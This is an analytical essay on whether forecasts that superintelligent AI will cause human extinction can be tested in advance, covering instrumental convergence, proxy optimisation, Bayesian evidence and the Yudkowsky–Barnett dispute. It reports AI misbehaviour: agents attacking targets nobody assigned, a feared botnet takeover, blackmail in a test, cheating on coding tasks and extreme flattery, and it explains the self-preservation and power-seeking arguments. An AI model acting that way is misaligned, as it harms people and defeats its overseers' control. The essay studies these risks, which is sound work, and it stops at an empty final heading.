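# Can arguments that AI will end in catastrophe be tested before it happens?

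## The dispute over predicting catastrophe from AI

Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill everyone, or permanently take control away from people, if companies keep making it more capable with current methods. Nobody can observe that outcome in advance, and afterwards there may be nobody left to learn from it. Proponents and skeptics of such arguments therefore also disagree about whether any earlier evidence would show who is right.

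The best-known case for catastrophe is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that if any group builds an AI smarter than humanity, using anything like present techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Book Review*). Mowshowitz agrees, but would put "probably" before "dies". Yudkowsky and Soares do not say when this will happen or claim to know how. They write that "pathways are harder to predict than endpoints", and they consider this endpoint easy to predict.

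Critics ask what people should expect to see before the catastrophe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the theory makes no testable predictions about the systems that come before the fatal one. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, dismisses the book's case as a chain of thought experiments, not the extraordinary evidence that an extraordinary claim needs. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is more sympathetic but also finds a gap in the account of the years before the catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues want a prediction so that they can check the theory, while Kraus points out that events before superhuman AI could change the outcome. Job losses, scams and bioterrorism incidents could alarm the public, and an alarmed public could prevent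 the catastrophe or alter its course.

### Easy calls and hard calls

The book's introduction is titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", according to Yudkowsky and Soares's *Resources for Introduction*, part of its online supplement. Quirk quotes the introduction's two main examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. Anyone can predict that a lottery player will lose, even though nobody can say which numbers the player will pick or which will come up. An ice cube dropped into a glass of hot water will melt, though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. Timing is usually a hard call. People have often foreseen that a technology was physically possible and that somebody would eventually build it, but guessed the year badly.

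The example closest to AI is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a human opponent can easily predict that Stockfish will win but can't predict its moves, because that would take a player at least as good. They extend this to AIs that act in the world, arguing that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its exact actions and the safer it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

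The Stockfish analogy supports only part of the thesis. People know what Stockfish aims for because programmers built it to win at chess. If a far more capable AI reliably achieves its aim, the outcome could be good or bad depending on the aim. The claim that the aim will be fatal to people needs separate support. The lottery and ice cube examples don't provide it, because their endings are easy calls only because people have seen many of both. Quirk, who finds much of the book persuasive, objects that the comparison to physics suggests the confidence people have in a natural law. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that easy calls can fail, citing Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

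The ice cube also illustrates four terms. A *convergence argument* is an argument that many starting points or routes lead to the same kind of outcome, for example that cubes of any shape, dropped from any angle into enough hot water, all melt. An *endpoint forecast* is a prediction of where a process ends, without how or when, such as that one cube in one glass will melt. A *path forecast* is a prediction of the order, timing or size of events on the way, such as "Half of it will be gone in a minute, and the corners will go first." An *intermediate prediction* is a prediction of something that people are more likely, or less likely, to see before the end if a particular theory is true. If ice melts because heat flows into it from the water, the reading on a thermometer in the glass should fall while most of the cube is still there.

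Someone who could never forecast the path can still predict the thermometer reading. That prediction follows from the explanation of why the cube melts, not from the claim that it will melt. Similarly, "everyone dies" implies nothing about what this year's AI systems will do, so any intermediate predictions have to come from the reasons that proponents give. Those reasons depend partly on how companies make AI.

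### How companies make present systems

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that determine its output. Engineers start with random weights and run the model on trillions of words of text to predict what comes next. For each weight, an algorithm works out whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have made the correct continuation more probable, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. After months of this, the model can write, translate and program. Engineers did not program these abilities directly, and nobody can predict the model's behavior by reading its 500 billion weights. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe engineers as growing an AI rather than crafting it.

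Companies then train the model further. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether some code runs. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the International AI Safety Report, improvements increasingly come from this later stage.

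An *agent* is a model that can use tools to run commands, browse the internet or send messages over many steps in pursuit of an assigned goal. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, date the rise of agents to 2025, when products such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex began to automate software tasks that take hours. Agents matter for testing because a program that runs commands on a network has many more chances to resist or evade people than one that only answers questions.

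None of these is yet a superintelligence, which is the subject of the book. Yudkowsky and Soares define *superintelligence* as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of problem that involves predicting or steering the world, at least where human performance leaves room for improvement. The definition doesn't specify a date or a test score.

### Two arguments for a bad ending

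One argument predicts what an AI will do from what would be useful for its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented it at a conference in March 2008. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so if it is capable enough, it will act to stay on. It will also try to copy itself to other machines and take resources, because more computing power and energy would let it play more and better chess. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument to the point about being switched off.

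The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that some intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Researchers now call the resulting behavior *power-seeking*, which means acting to gain or keep resources, options or influence beyond what the assigned task calls for. Bostrom pairs the thesis with a second claim, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so nobody can count on a very intelligent machine to have kind goals. He explicitly offers instrumental convergence as a tool for prediction, which should let people foresee some of what a superintelligence does while knowing almost nothing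 about its final goals.

The other argument starts from the fact that people cannot put what they want directly into a training algorithm, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as a test score or a human rater's approval. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high scores on the proxy. When the pressure is weak, the proxy and the real aim tend to rise together. Strong pressure also selects for ways of raising the score that do nothing for the aim or damage it. Omohundro's chess robot illustrated a version of this problem in 2008. If the robot keeps a count of games won and its designers tell it to make that count as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing chess.

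Omohundro thought that designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the world, not the counter. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that present methods allow this, because a trained system may not even pursue the proxy. In Mowshowitz's summary, training produces a set of drives that happened to yield high scores during training but may not do so afterwards. Evolution similarly selected people for reproduction, but people like ice cream and use birth control. Researchers use the term *misalignment* when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend.

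The two arguments supply reasons that the Stockfish analogy lacks. The argument from proxies gives a reason to expect that a powerful AI's goals will differ from what people want. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect trouble from nearly any goal that differs, since people control the off switch and use resources that the AI could use for something else. Both are convergence arguments because they are supposed to hold across many designs, companies and goals.

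Omohundro's claim is about "sufficiently powerful" systems, Bostrom's about agents with "a sufficient level of intelligence", and Mowshowitz's about a system that is "sufficiently capable". None of them says how much is sufficient. That makes the arguments hard to refute with today's machines, because a proponent can always reply that a well-behaved system was too weak to count. But Bostrom adds that an agent becomes more likely to recognize these intermediate aims as its intelligence grows, other things being equal, and people can try to check this trend on systems of different strengths.

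Many of the experts best placed to judge the argument for catastrophe hardly know it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. The least familiar respondents were also the least worried. Answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. About half (51%) nevertheless agreed that drives toward self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI, and 35% agreed that people can always turn a badly behaved AI off. The evidence is thin, because only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and worried people may read up on the subject because they are worried. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that both camps have weighed the same theory against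 the same data.

### Decisions that cannot wait for the outcome

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. The treaty would be useful only before anyone builds superintelligence, so governments would have to sign it based on their argument that AI will end in catastrophe and whatever evidence exists by then. It therefore matters a great deal whether that argument implies anything that could be observed beforehand.

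Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described the same bind. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from June, recalls how hard it was to design policy, or to persuade anyone to want it, before AI's radical effects were visible. By September, Amodei thought enough had become visible. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown, citing two recent observations: AI had begun to speed up the building of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had told them to attack. The essay also warned that within six to twelve months a comparable but more capable swarm could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The warning is hedged with "could", but by September 2027 people will at least be able to ask whether AI agents have that ability.

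In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He outlines legislation with testing requirements and speed limits. Lotz (2026) reported on the essay on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

People who want to halt AI development and people who want to slow it disagree partly about how much researchers can learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that those ideas must then work the first time on an AI that can. If results from the weaker systems do not carry over, more time studying them would help little. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because people could not have learned much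 about the danger from the weak models of that time, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". On that view, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Barnett and colleagues trust ordinary trial and error even more. They point out that language models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as OpenAI released them, watched for problems and fixed them.

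A public dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows how easily the two sides can argue from different ideas of what would count as a test. The blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined, and they exchanged open letters instead. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) criticized Pinker's record of predictions. He said that Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would keep failing at simple problems such as adding one trophy to two, and that the next model solved that one. Pinker (2026) replied on November 23 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* by quoting a scenario Alexander had coauthored, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

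Alexander's examples are good evidence that skeptics have underestimated how capable AI would become, but much weaker evidence about what a very capable AI would do. Pinker criticizes a path forecast, which will have been wrong if 2030 passes uneventfully. That outcome would not affect the conditional claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which names no year.

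## Predicting where a process ends without predicting its route

Forecasts of how a process will end, but not when, are common in science, and some are extremely reliable. For example, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of decaying in the next minute for as long as it lasts. Studying the atom more closely would not help anyone predict whether it will decay in the first minute. Whether it will have decayed after an hour is much easier to predict, because the probability that it survives all sixty minutes is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 9 in 10¹⁹.

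A forecast that an atom will decay can be tested before the atom decays if the forecast includes a rate. An atom with a half-life of one minute has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten minutes, so if it lasts that long, the physicist should start to doubt the half-life. If the forecast is only that the atom will decay one day, no wait could refute it.

If an event is unlikely in any given year, its absence in the first few years is only weak evidence against a forecast that it will eventually happen. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of an old politician who has a 4% chance of developing dementia each year. A false alarm two years ago doesn't show that the politician is well today, because there was about an 8% chance of dementia developing since then. At a constant 4% a year, the chance of dementia takes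 about 17 years to reach 50%, so several years without it are likely even if the forecast is right.

### Chemistry, climate, asteroids and chess

Chemists can often predict the final mixture of a reaction whose intermediate compounds are hard to detect. If equal amounts of hydrogen and iodine vapor are sealed in a flask at about 450°C, they combine into hydrogen iodide until nearly 80% of each has reacted. Pure hydrogen iodide in the same flask breaks down until it reaches the same mixture. Nobody can predict which molecules will collide or when, but chemists can calculate the final proportions from a measured constant. Such forecasts can also be correct but useless, because the change may be extremely slow. At room temperature and pressure, graphite is a more stable form of carbon than diamond, so diamonds should turn into graphite, but too slowly to matter to anyone who owns one.

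People who defend endpoint forecasts often point out that scientists can project the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months from now. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, has objected that this compares an average with a single event. Averages are easier to predict at any distance. If we compare like with like, the nearer date is usually easier to predict. The climate of 2040 is easier to project than the climate of 2100, and the weather in three days is easier to forecast than the weather in ten. Climate projections also depend on the route, since scientists have to assume how much carbon dioxide people will emit in each decade.

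The asteroid is an even worse example of predicting an endpoint without predicting the route, because an astronomer who predicts an impact has calculated the asteroid's orbit. The same calculation gives its position next Tuesday, which anyone with a good enough telescope can check.

Stockfish is a better case. Its opponent can predict the winner but not the moves, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue. In a footnote to *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they explain that someone can be sure of the result without being sure of the moves, even though the rules of chess are fully known and the moves determine the result, because a person who knows the rules does not know everything that follows from them. When the stronger player makes a surprising move, a spectator learns something about the position and should take that into account in judging who will win.

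When the chess engine Stockfish makes a surprising move, it is sensible to treat the move as a sign of hidden strength, because engines have beaten people in so many games. Without such a record, treating every surprise this way would be a bad habit, because no surprise could then count against the forecast that Stockfish will win. The forecast can also be checked before the game ends by having a second engine score the position after each move. Against an ordinary player, the scores should soon shift in Stockfish's favor. The forecast also depends on the starting position, since a grandmaster would have a good chance of beating Stockfish if it began without its queen.

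### What has to be true of the process

The philosopher Elliott Sober gave an influential account of this kind of reasoning in *Equilibrium explanation* (1983). Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* describes one of Sober's examples, a population with two types of organism, A and B, in which each type has more offspring than the other when it is in the minority. The population therefore moves toward the mix at which both types do equally well. A biologist who finds the population at that mix can explain the mix without knowing how the population started or what happened to it on the way. Sober grants that the biologist is "in one natural sense, ignorant of the event's cause", but still counts this as an explanation.

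The outcome is harder to predict if each type instead does better when it is common. A population at exactly the balanced mix would stay there, but any chance surplus of A would grow. Sober calls such an equilibrium unstable. The population would probably end up as all A or all B. Those are *absorbing states*, meaning that the forces in the model cannot move the population out of them. Sober also distinguishes global equilibria, which a system reaches from any starting point, from local ones, which it reaches only from some. Forecasters need to know more about the starting point when the equilibrium is more local.

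R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio works like the first version of the example. When females are scarce, daughters have more offspring on average than sons, so parents who tend to produce daughters get more grandchildren. That tendency spreads until the sexes are equally common. Sober's *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* explains that this requires random mating and parents who differ in the mix of sons and daughters they produce. Biologists can use the model to work out what happens if its conditions hold, but not when, where or how often they hold in nature.

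Philosophers still argue about whether these explanations are causal. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, contends that many of them do not accurately represent the causes of the system they explain. Pendergraft replies to Sober that they do give causal information, though about a range of possible histories and not the actual one. A biologist who expects a stable equilibrium for Sober's reason also expects the rare type to become more common in any population that has not reached it yet, and can test that prediction by counting.

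So an endpoint forecast needs an end state that attracts or traps the system, and the system has to arrive there from nearly every possible starting state in the time available. If the system has a probability of at least *p* of falling into a trap each year, whatever state it is in, the chance that it is still free after *k* years is at most (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which shrinks toward zero as *k* grows. The atom follows the same rule, with minutes in place of years and *p* equal to one half.

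The argument depends on *p* staying above some fixed minimum. If the risk of a catastrophe is 10% every year, the chance of avoiding it for fifty years is about 0.5%. If the risk starts at 10% but people learn to halve it every year, the chance of avoiding it forever is about 81%. So extinction is not inevitable just because it is irreversible. A proponent also has to argue that people will not reduce the risk quickly enough, and Barnett and colleagues, who trust in trial and error, disagree most with this claim.

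### Two urns that look alike at first

In *Path Dependence* (2006), Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan, uses urns of colored balls to separate the ways in which history can matter. The Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this many times. Page's "Balancing Process" is identical except that the person adds a ball of the opposite color.

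In the Pólya urn, drawing a color makes that color more likely to be drawn again. *History Matters* gives the chance that the next draw is maroon as (*k* + 1)/(*r* + 2) if *k* of the first *r* draws were maroon, and states that every final share of a color is equally likely. One urn may settle at 80% maroon and another at 37%. In the balancing urn, the chance is (*r* − *k* + 1)/(*r* + 2), so a run of maroon makes brown more likely, and the share always settles at one half.

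Both urns are special cases of the model in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), in which the probability that the next ball added is maroon is an "urn function" *f*(*x*) of the current share *x* of maroon balls. When the urn holds *n* balls, each draw changes the share by (*f*(*x*) − *x*)/(*n* + 1) on average. In the Pólya urn, *f*(*x*) = *x*, so the average change is always zero. The share still varies at random, but it settles as the urn fills, because each new ball changes it less. In the balancing urn, *f*(*x*) = 1 − *x*, so the average change is (1 − 2*x*)/(*n* + 1), which is negative when more than half the balls are maroon and positive when fewer than half are.

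That push is there from the first draw, but it is hard to see at first. The probabilities after four draws are as follows.

| Split between the colors after four draws | Pólya urn | Balancing urn |
|---|---|---|
| 2–2 | 20% | 55% |
| 3–1, either way | 40% | 43% |
| 4–0, either way | 40% | 2% |

A 3–1 split is almost no evidence about which urn produced it. A 4–0 split is strong evidence for the Pólya urn, and a 2–2 split is modest evidence for the balancing urn. After 100 draws the two are much easier to tell apart, because the balancing urn produces between 44 and 56 maroon draws 97% of the time and the Pólya urn only 13% of the time. In the balancing urn, the maroon share of the draws typically differs from one half by about 18 percentage points after four draws, 3 points after a hundred and 0.3 points after ten thousand. In the Pólya urn, the range of possible shares never narrows.

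The share in a Pólya urn does settle down, however, so a share that has stopped moving is no evidence that it had to stop there. A final share near one half doesn't prove that something pushed it there either, since about one Pólya urn in eight ends up about that close by chance. The surest test is to start many urns and see whether they all end at the same share. Biologists can sometimes run a similar test by replaying evolution, but the transition to superintelligence will happen only once.

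### Which kinds of history matter

Page calls a process *outcome-dependent* if what happens in one period depends on what happened before, and *equilibrium-dependent* if the long-run pattern does. The balancing urn is only outcome-dependent. Page's historical example is the westward expansion of the United States. The regions that gained people in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the three years before, but settlers might well have reached California even without the gold strike. Showing that each step in AI development depends on earlier accidents is therefore a weak objection to the argument for catastrophe. A critic would have to show that those accidents change where the process ends.

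Page reserves *path dependence* for processes in which the order of events matters. The Pólya urn does not qualify, because after three maroon draws and one brown, the next draw has the same odds whatever order they came in. Page calls such processes "phat-dependent", using an anagram of "path". Other writers are less strict, and a Stanford introduction, also called *Path Dependence*, includes the Pólya urn. This report's question concerns endings, so the relevant kind of *path dependence* is in the final state, where the same events in a different order can lead to a different outcome.

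Another of Page's urns, the "Cascade", has that property. It also starts with one ball of each color, and the person returns each drawn ball without adding any. Once the same color comes up three times in a row, the person removes the other ball, which locks the urn into that color. Three maroons and a brown lock the urn if the brown comes first, but not if it comes third. The urn will predictably lock, after seven draws on average, but it is equally likely to lock into either color. An argument that AI will bring some irreversible change supports a forecast of this kind. Showing that the change will be a catastrophe and not, say, a lasting and safe arrangement takes a further argument.

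Page thinks people are too quick to claim that history matters in the long run, and cites the Ergodic Theorem against them. If a system has a finite number of states, if the rules for moving between them never change, and if it can get from any state to any other, however improbably, it has only one long-run pattern. But Page warns that a system with very many states can take so long to reach equilibrium that the equilibrium becomes "a meaningless prediction". The theorem also does little to support the argument for catastrophe. Extinction violates one of its conditions because a system can't get from extinction to any other state, and new inventions and laws violate another because they change the rules.

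Reinforcement does not guarantee an open ending either. In Page's "Biased Polya Process", drawing either color makes that color more likely next time, but the reinforcement for brown is so much stronger that brown always takes over. *Revised-Path Dependence*, a later paper that Page co-wrote, finds that the Pólya urn's open ending is unusual. In the broad class of processes it covers, nearly all end either with everything the same or with an equal split, and a bias in the random draws toward one outcome leaves only one possible ending. This offers proponents some encouragement, since even a modest bias in a constant direction may be enough to determine where a process ends, but they still have to show that such a bias exists and which outcome it favors.

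### Does the Stockfish analogy carry over to AI?

In May 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) explained how it planned to persuade the public, having put policy and communications ahead of technical research. Barnett criticized the institute in the online discussion that followed. When someone offered the chess engine Stockfish as an example of a process whose outcome is easy to predict, Barnett replied that the analogy leaves out most of what one would need to know.

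Chess is a zero-sum game, in which one player can win only if the other loses. Barnett asked why building an advanced AI should start a game like that. An employer and an employee, for instance, can both gain from their dealings. Barnett also asked who the players are. The analogy treats humanity as one player and all AIs as the other, but people have conflicting interests and AIs might too. The AI also may not be trying to win, because it might not be an agent or might not want this kind of victory.

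Barnett's last question was what "winning" means. The rules of chess define victory, but an AI could win by ending up with more resources than people have or by killing everyone, and those outcomes are enormously different for people.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of their book's supplement, they write that Stockfish "funnels reality toward that singular end", but they also call the destination of steering a free parameter, meaning that how well a mind steers doesn't determine what it steers toward. Two minds that are very good at predicting the sky's color will both predict blue, gray or black, because they are predicting the same sky, but two very good generals can fight for opposite sides. They see this difference as the source of the danger, since making an AI more capable improves its predictions without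 improving its aims.

Their answer to Barnett's first and last questions therefore has to come from the arguments about proxies and instrumental convergence, so the forecast is only as reliable as those arguments.

Barnett granted that some endpoints, such as those of chemical reactions, are easier to predict than the steps before them. But chemists have theory and experiments to show that a mixture will settle. Barnett had seen no comparable argument that the world after advanced AI will settle into a predictable state that hardly depends on how people develop the technology. Even if it does, someone would still have to show that this state has no people in it. Barnett seems right about the burden of proof. A proponent has to identify a push toward the predicted endpoint, as Sober's biologist can, and not just give examples of other processes with predictable endings.

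### What an endpoint forecast commits its holder to

Another participant in the 2024 discussion took a middle position, arguing that knowing how a process ends usually allows some predictions specific to the theory, though not a prediction of everything that happens on the way. Scientists who project the climate of 2100 can't predict tomorrow's weather, but they also have projections for 2040 and 2070, and it would be suspicious if they did not. People who forecast that COVID-19 would infect millions within five months also had a figure for two months, even if they had no idea how hard it would be to make a vaccine. The same applies to scale, in that someone who predicts that a nuclear war would kill billions can explain how a single bomb could kill millions.

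A third person objected that this is not always true. Leonardo da Vinci thought that people would be able to fly because birds can, and he was right, although nobody had a working machine and early designers wrongly copied birds' wings. Superintelligence could be similar, since human brains show that intelligence is physically possible and nothing suggests that they are the best that physics allows. Barnett replied that this supports only the claims that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, which he accepted. He was disputing the much stronger claim that catastrophe is more than 80% likely this century without a global pause. An example like the bird can show that an outcome is possible, but a forecaster who claims that it is very likely has to say what drives the process toward it, and in most cases people can look for that driver before the process ends.

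In Sober's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares are describing a local equilibrium. Their forecast applies only if somebody builds an AI smarter than humanity with "anything like" present techniques, so they need to specify which techniques count. If five more years of ordinary engineering would produce techniques that don't, the forecast could be correct and still not apply to what companies eventually build.

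Within that range, the forecast does not specify a year, a company or a method of killing. It also does not predict smaller disasters beforehand or bad behavior from any particular chatbot, so their absence does not refute it. It does require that something pushes AI systems built in many different ways toward aims people did not intend, that people's corrections will not keep up with that push, and that no safe arrangement is likely to become permanent first. If the push grows with capability, as Bostrom suggests, researchers should be able to find some of it in systems too weak to be dangerous.

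A proponent could instead hold that the push appears only above some level of capability that no system has reached. That would explain why weaker systems behave well, but it is an additional claim about AI, and the proponent needs a reason for it other than the lack of earlier signs.

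## When an observation counts for or against a theory

In 2024 Matthew Barnett complained that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) "rarely provide any novel predictions" about what will happen before an AI catastrophe, and that their theories therefore seem unfalsifiable. He thought that because technology has mostly turned out well so far, people should start with a low estimate of the danger and distrust purely theoretical arguments for raising it.

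This complaint conflates three demands, though a theory can meet one and fail another. A critic can ask that a theory be refutable by some possible observation, that it predict something new, or that it make some observation more probable than a rival theory does.

### What Popper, Lakatos and Bayes ask for

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory has to rule out some possible observations. Einstein's general relativity implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight by a definite amount, so the astronomers who photographed stars near the sun during the eclipse of 1919 could have refuted it. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, in which feelings of inferiority could explain equally well why one man drowns a child and another dies trying to save one.

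*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* passes Popper's test in principle, because it rules out people surviving if somebody builds a superintelligence with present techniques. But nobody can safely check that prediction by building one, so Barnett and colleagues don't expect Yudkowsky and Soares to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They instead call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing about earlier systems.

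Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's in London, pointed out that scientists rarely drop a theory because one prediction failed. They keep its central claims and change something less central. Lakatos asked whether such changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, or only fit the theory to facts that other people discovered. Although Barnett and colleagues call it unfalsifiability, their most damaging charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares have only fitted their theory to such facts afterward. They write that the pair foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would get friendly behavior from them, and have answered each surprise by arguing that their theory was compatible with it all along.

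The third demand, which comes from Bayes' theorem, is to compare theories by their *likelihood ratio*, the probability of an observation if one theory is true divided by its probability if a rival is true. The observation need not be new. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Einstein derived the extra turning from general relativity, and the observation was strong evidence for his theory because it was so improbable under Newton's.

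### How far one observation should move people

Suppose an observation has a probability of 0.6 if a theory is true and 0.3 if its rival is true, and that one of the two must be true. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.3, or 2, so by Bayes's theorem the observation doubles the odds on the theory. For someone who was 90% confident in the theory, the odds rise from 9:1 to 18:1, or about 95%. For someone who was 1% confident, they rise from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%.

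If people look and the observation does not occur, the ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.7, or about 0.57, and everyone's confidence falls.

| Confidence in the theory before | After seeing it | After not seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 84% |
| 50% | 67% | 36% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.6% |

The believer and the doubter still disagree enormously afterwards, even if neither is dogmatic. The doubter would need seven independent observations of this strength to rise above 50%, and the believer would need four misses in a row to fall just below it.

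When an observation is equally probable under both theories, the ratio is 1 and nobody should change their mind. This holds whether both probabilities are 0.6 or 0.01, so even a startling observation can be worthless as a test. Barnett and colleagues, making a different point, describe a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker may be generous or may be plotting to poison everyone. Both theories predict cookies, so the cookies aren't evidence for either over the other. People eat them because they already thought poisoners were rare.

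Barnett and colleagues argue that it is similarly implausible that today's AIs secretly want to kill everyone. This argument concerns the starting estimate, not whether anyone can test the idea. The starting estimate is harder to settle for AI than for coworkers, because people have met many coworkers. When Barnett appealed in 2024 to technology's good record, another participant asked what law ensures that technology won't cause a catastrophe tomorrow if it hasn't caused one yet.

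### Is one side less testable than the other?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Barnett that a theory can be unfalsifiable only relative to another theory, because a test always compares two. If a pessimist and an optimist expect the same events until it is nearly too late, neither can test their view against the other's before then. Kokotajlo considered this unfortunate for everyone, but not a reason to think the pessimist is wrong. A rule that untestable claims are probably false would count against both a claim and its denial.

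Another defender compared the situation to a fire in a room with a dog in it. People who expect the dog to die also expect the room to get hotter and brighter. That prediction can test their view against the view that the fire will go out, but not against the view that it will spread and the dog will survive. People who warned about AI early on likewise made predictions that set them apart from those who thought general-purpose AI was impossible in their lifetimes. Kokotajlo was frustrated that critics who had once denied such AI was coming now accepted it and complained that the rest of the theory was untestable.

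The early warnings deserve credit for predicting capable AI, but an optimist who expected equally capable AI made the same prediction, so the prediction's success does not help anyone choose between the optimist and MIRI.

Martin Randall, another participant, replied to Kokotajlo that refutability in the usual sense is not symmetric. One theory might imply that the sky is green, a second that it is not green, and a third that it could be either. Looking at the sky will refute one of the first two, but it can never refute the third. Randall considered it a point in a theory's favor that it could be refuted this way.

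Kokotajlo and Randall were using different definitions, and the likelihood ratio shows what is right in each. Suppose an optimistic theory gives a 90% chance that the next AI system will behave well in some test, while a noncommittal theory gives 50%. Someone evenly split between the theories should lower their probability for the noncommittal one to 36% if the system behaves well, and raise it to 83% if it behaves badly. The noncommittal theory is therefore testable, but only because its rival makes a firmer prediction. When that prediction comes true, the noncommittal theory becomes less probable even though it allowed for the result, so pointing out that it did is a poor defense.

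Kokotajlo did think complaints about falsifiability were useful for judging people. Fortune-tellers and pundits avoid saying anything that could prove them wrong, so it is sensible to trust them less. Kokotajlo rated MIRI above the average intellectual in this respect, though below some others who worry about AI. Barnett said that "unfalsifiable" did not fit Kokotajlo, who had published detailed predictions for the next several years. Kokotajlo describes his views on AI as a milder version of MIRI's, so whether views of this kind can be tested depends on how much their holders are willing to specify.

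### Which theory, and compared with what?

Barnett and colleagues' 2025 essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also makes an argument that is hard to reconcile with its title. Millions of people use AIs every day and often give them new tools, yet hardly anyone catches an AI plotting to kill everyone, which is what they think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "would most naturally predict". If the theory predicts plots and there are none, it has failed a test, so it must make some predictions about present systems.

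The two charges could both be fair if they concern two versions of the theory, a bold one that people take from the book and a cautious one that its defenders fall back on. S.K., a forum user who answered the essay point by point, defends a cautious version, arguing that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so none would gain anything by trying. If that is right, the absence of plots is about equally probable on either side's theory and shouldn't change anyone's mind. But a proponent who argues this can't consistently cite a plot by an equally weak model as strong confirmation.

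A likelihood ratio also depends on which rival theory is used for comparison. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behavior by recent AIs, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery. They say the list is exactly what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and contrast that theory with the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues instead compare alien drives with "human drives". They think the list supports human drives better, because people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. Both comparisons could be correct, because the same behavior can be strong evidence against the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice without being evidence against the theory that AIs have human drives.

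S.K. does not accept that all AI behavior looks human, citing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developed a persona obsessed with spirals. S.K. also doubts that human drives would be much comfort, since ordinary Germans came to support the Nazis. A reader who commented on a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay agreed, adding that one superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be a disaster. Testing whether AIs have alien or human drives therefore seems to me too narrow, since even a conclusive result might barely change the probability of catastrophe.

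### Changing one's mind by reasoning alone

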